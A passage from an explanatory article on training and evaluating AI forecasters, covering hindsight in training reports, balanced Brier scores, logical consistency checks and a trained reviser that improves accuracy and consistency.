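Suppose a new deal has a true failure probability of 0.10, and the market's estimate a week later is also 0.10. The target is 0.73 if the deal fails and 0.03 if it doesn't, which averages 0.10. The target's variance is about half that of the outcome alone. If the true probability were 0.20 and the market still implied 0.10, the average target would be 0.17. The market's error would enter the target only once, at 30% of its size.

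The model also learned to imitate reasoning shaped by later information. After each training deal ended, one AI system identified which early signs had turned out to matter. Another then wrote a report as if on the original forecast date, using only facts known by then but choosing them based on what happened later. This risks hindsight bias, because a warning sign in a failed deal may have been just as common in deals that succeeded.

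Jajal and colleagues guarded against this by testing on 404 later deals. They used a version of the Brier score that gives failed and successful deals equal total weight.

| Forecaster | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price, unadjusted | 0.229 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.201 |
| Market price, recalibrated | 0.199 |
| Trained model | 0.151 |
| Trained without the later market price | 0.181 |
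| Trained without hindsight in the reports | 0.183 |

Mixing in the market price improved the training targets, even though the price forecast less accurately than the model trained on it. The experiment doesn't show why, because mixing in any moderate probability makes the targets less extreme, and the paper's comparisons don't include a fixed base rate or the price on the forecast date. Either comparison would help show how much of the gain came from what investors learned in those seven days.

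The balanced score also makes the table a limited guide to ordinary accuracy. About 84% of the deals closed as announced, so giving both outcomes equal weight favours forecasters that overstate the risk of failure.

### Checking consistency before the outcome

Developers can also test a forecaster on open questions by checking whether its answers are logically consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten logical rules for this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. Another requires the probability that two events both happen to equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

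The rule closest to TD learning is

F(P) = F(P | Q)·F(Q) + F(P | not Q)·[1 − F(Q)]

where F is the model's forecast. If P is the bridge opening on time and Q is a good inspection, the May figures satisfy it: 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.35. This is the law of iterated expectations applied on a single date. It compares the present forecast with what the model now says it would believe after each result, whereas a step residual uses what the model really says later.

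A program that always answers 0.5 passes this check and has no step residuals. It fails the rule for two events, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Checks across different questions can therefore expose some uninformative forecasts that have no step residuals.

Paleka and colleagues found that, among the language models they tested, those that broke the rules less often tended to have better Brier scores. For some rules, including the one for two events, the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a model's answers to make them more consistent didn't improve its accuracy, so greater consistency can accompany better accuracy without causing it.

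Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved accuracy and logical consistency together. They trained a second language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and then revise the probabilities. They trained it on real outcomes, penalized inconsistency and encouraged it to stay close to the original forecasts. On new questions, it reduced the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 from 0.152 to 0.138 and cut inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

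| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to exact consistency | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model as reviser | +4.0% | −100% |

Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than either of the two methods that removed every consistency violation, and one of those methods made accuracy worse. Without access to the forecaster's reasoning, the trained reviser's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the evidence in that reasoning, and making the forecasts consistent would not have been enough to produce it.

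None of these rules compares forecasts made on different dates. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to the same prompt, with no news between them. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) introduces new evidence and compares models' revisions with human forecasters' in direction and size.

A developer could test whether consistency over time predicts accuracy by measuring many forecasters' step residuals on open questions and comparing them with the forecasters' Brier scores once the questions resolve. The test would need to include forecasters trained on their own later forecasts, because in Fujimoto and colleagues' robot experiments the method that minimised residuals directly often had the larger value errors.
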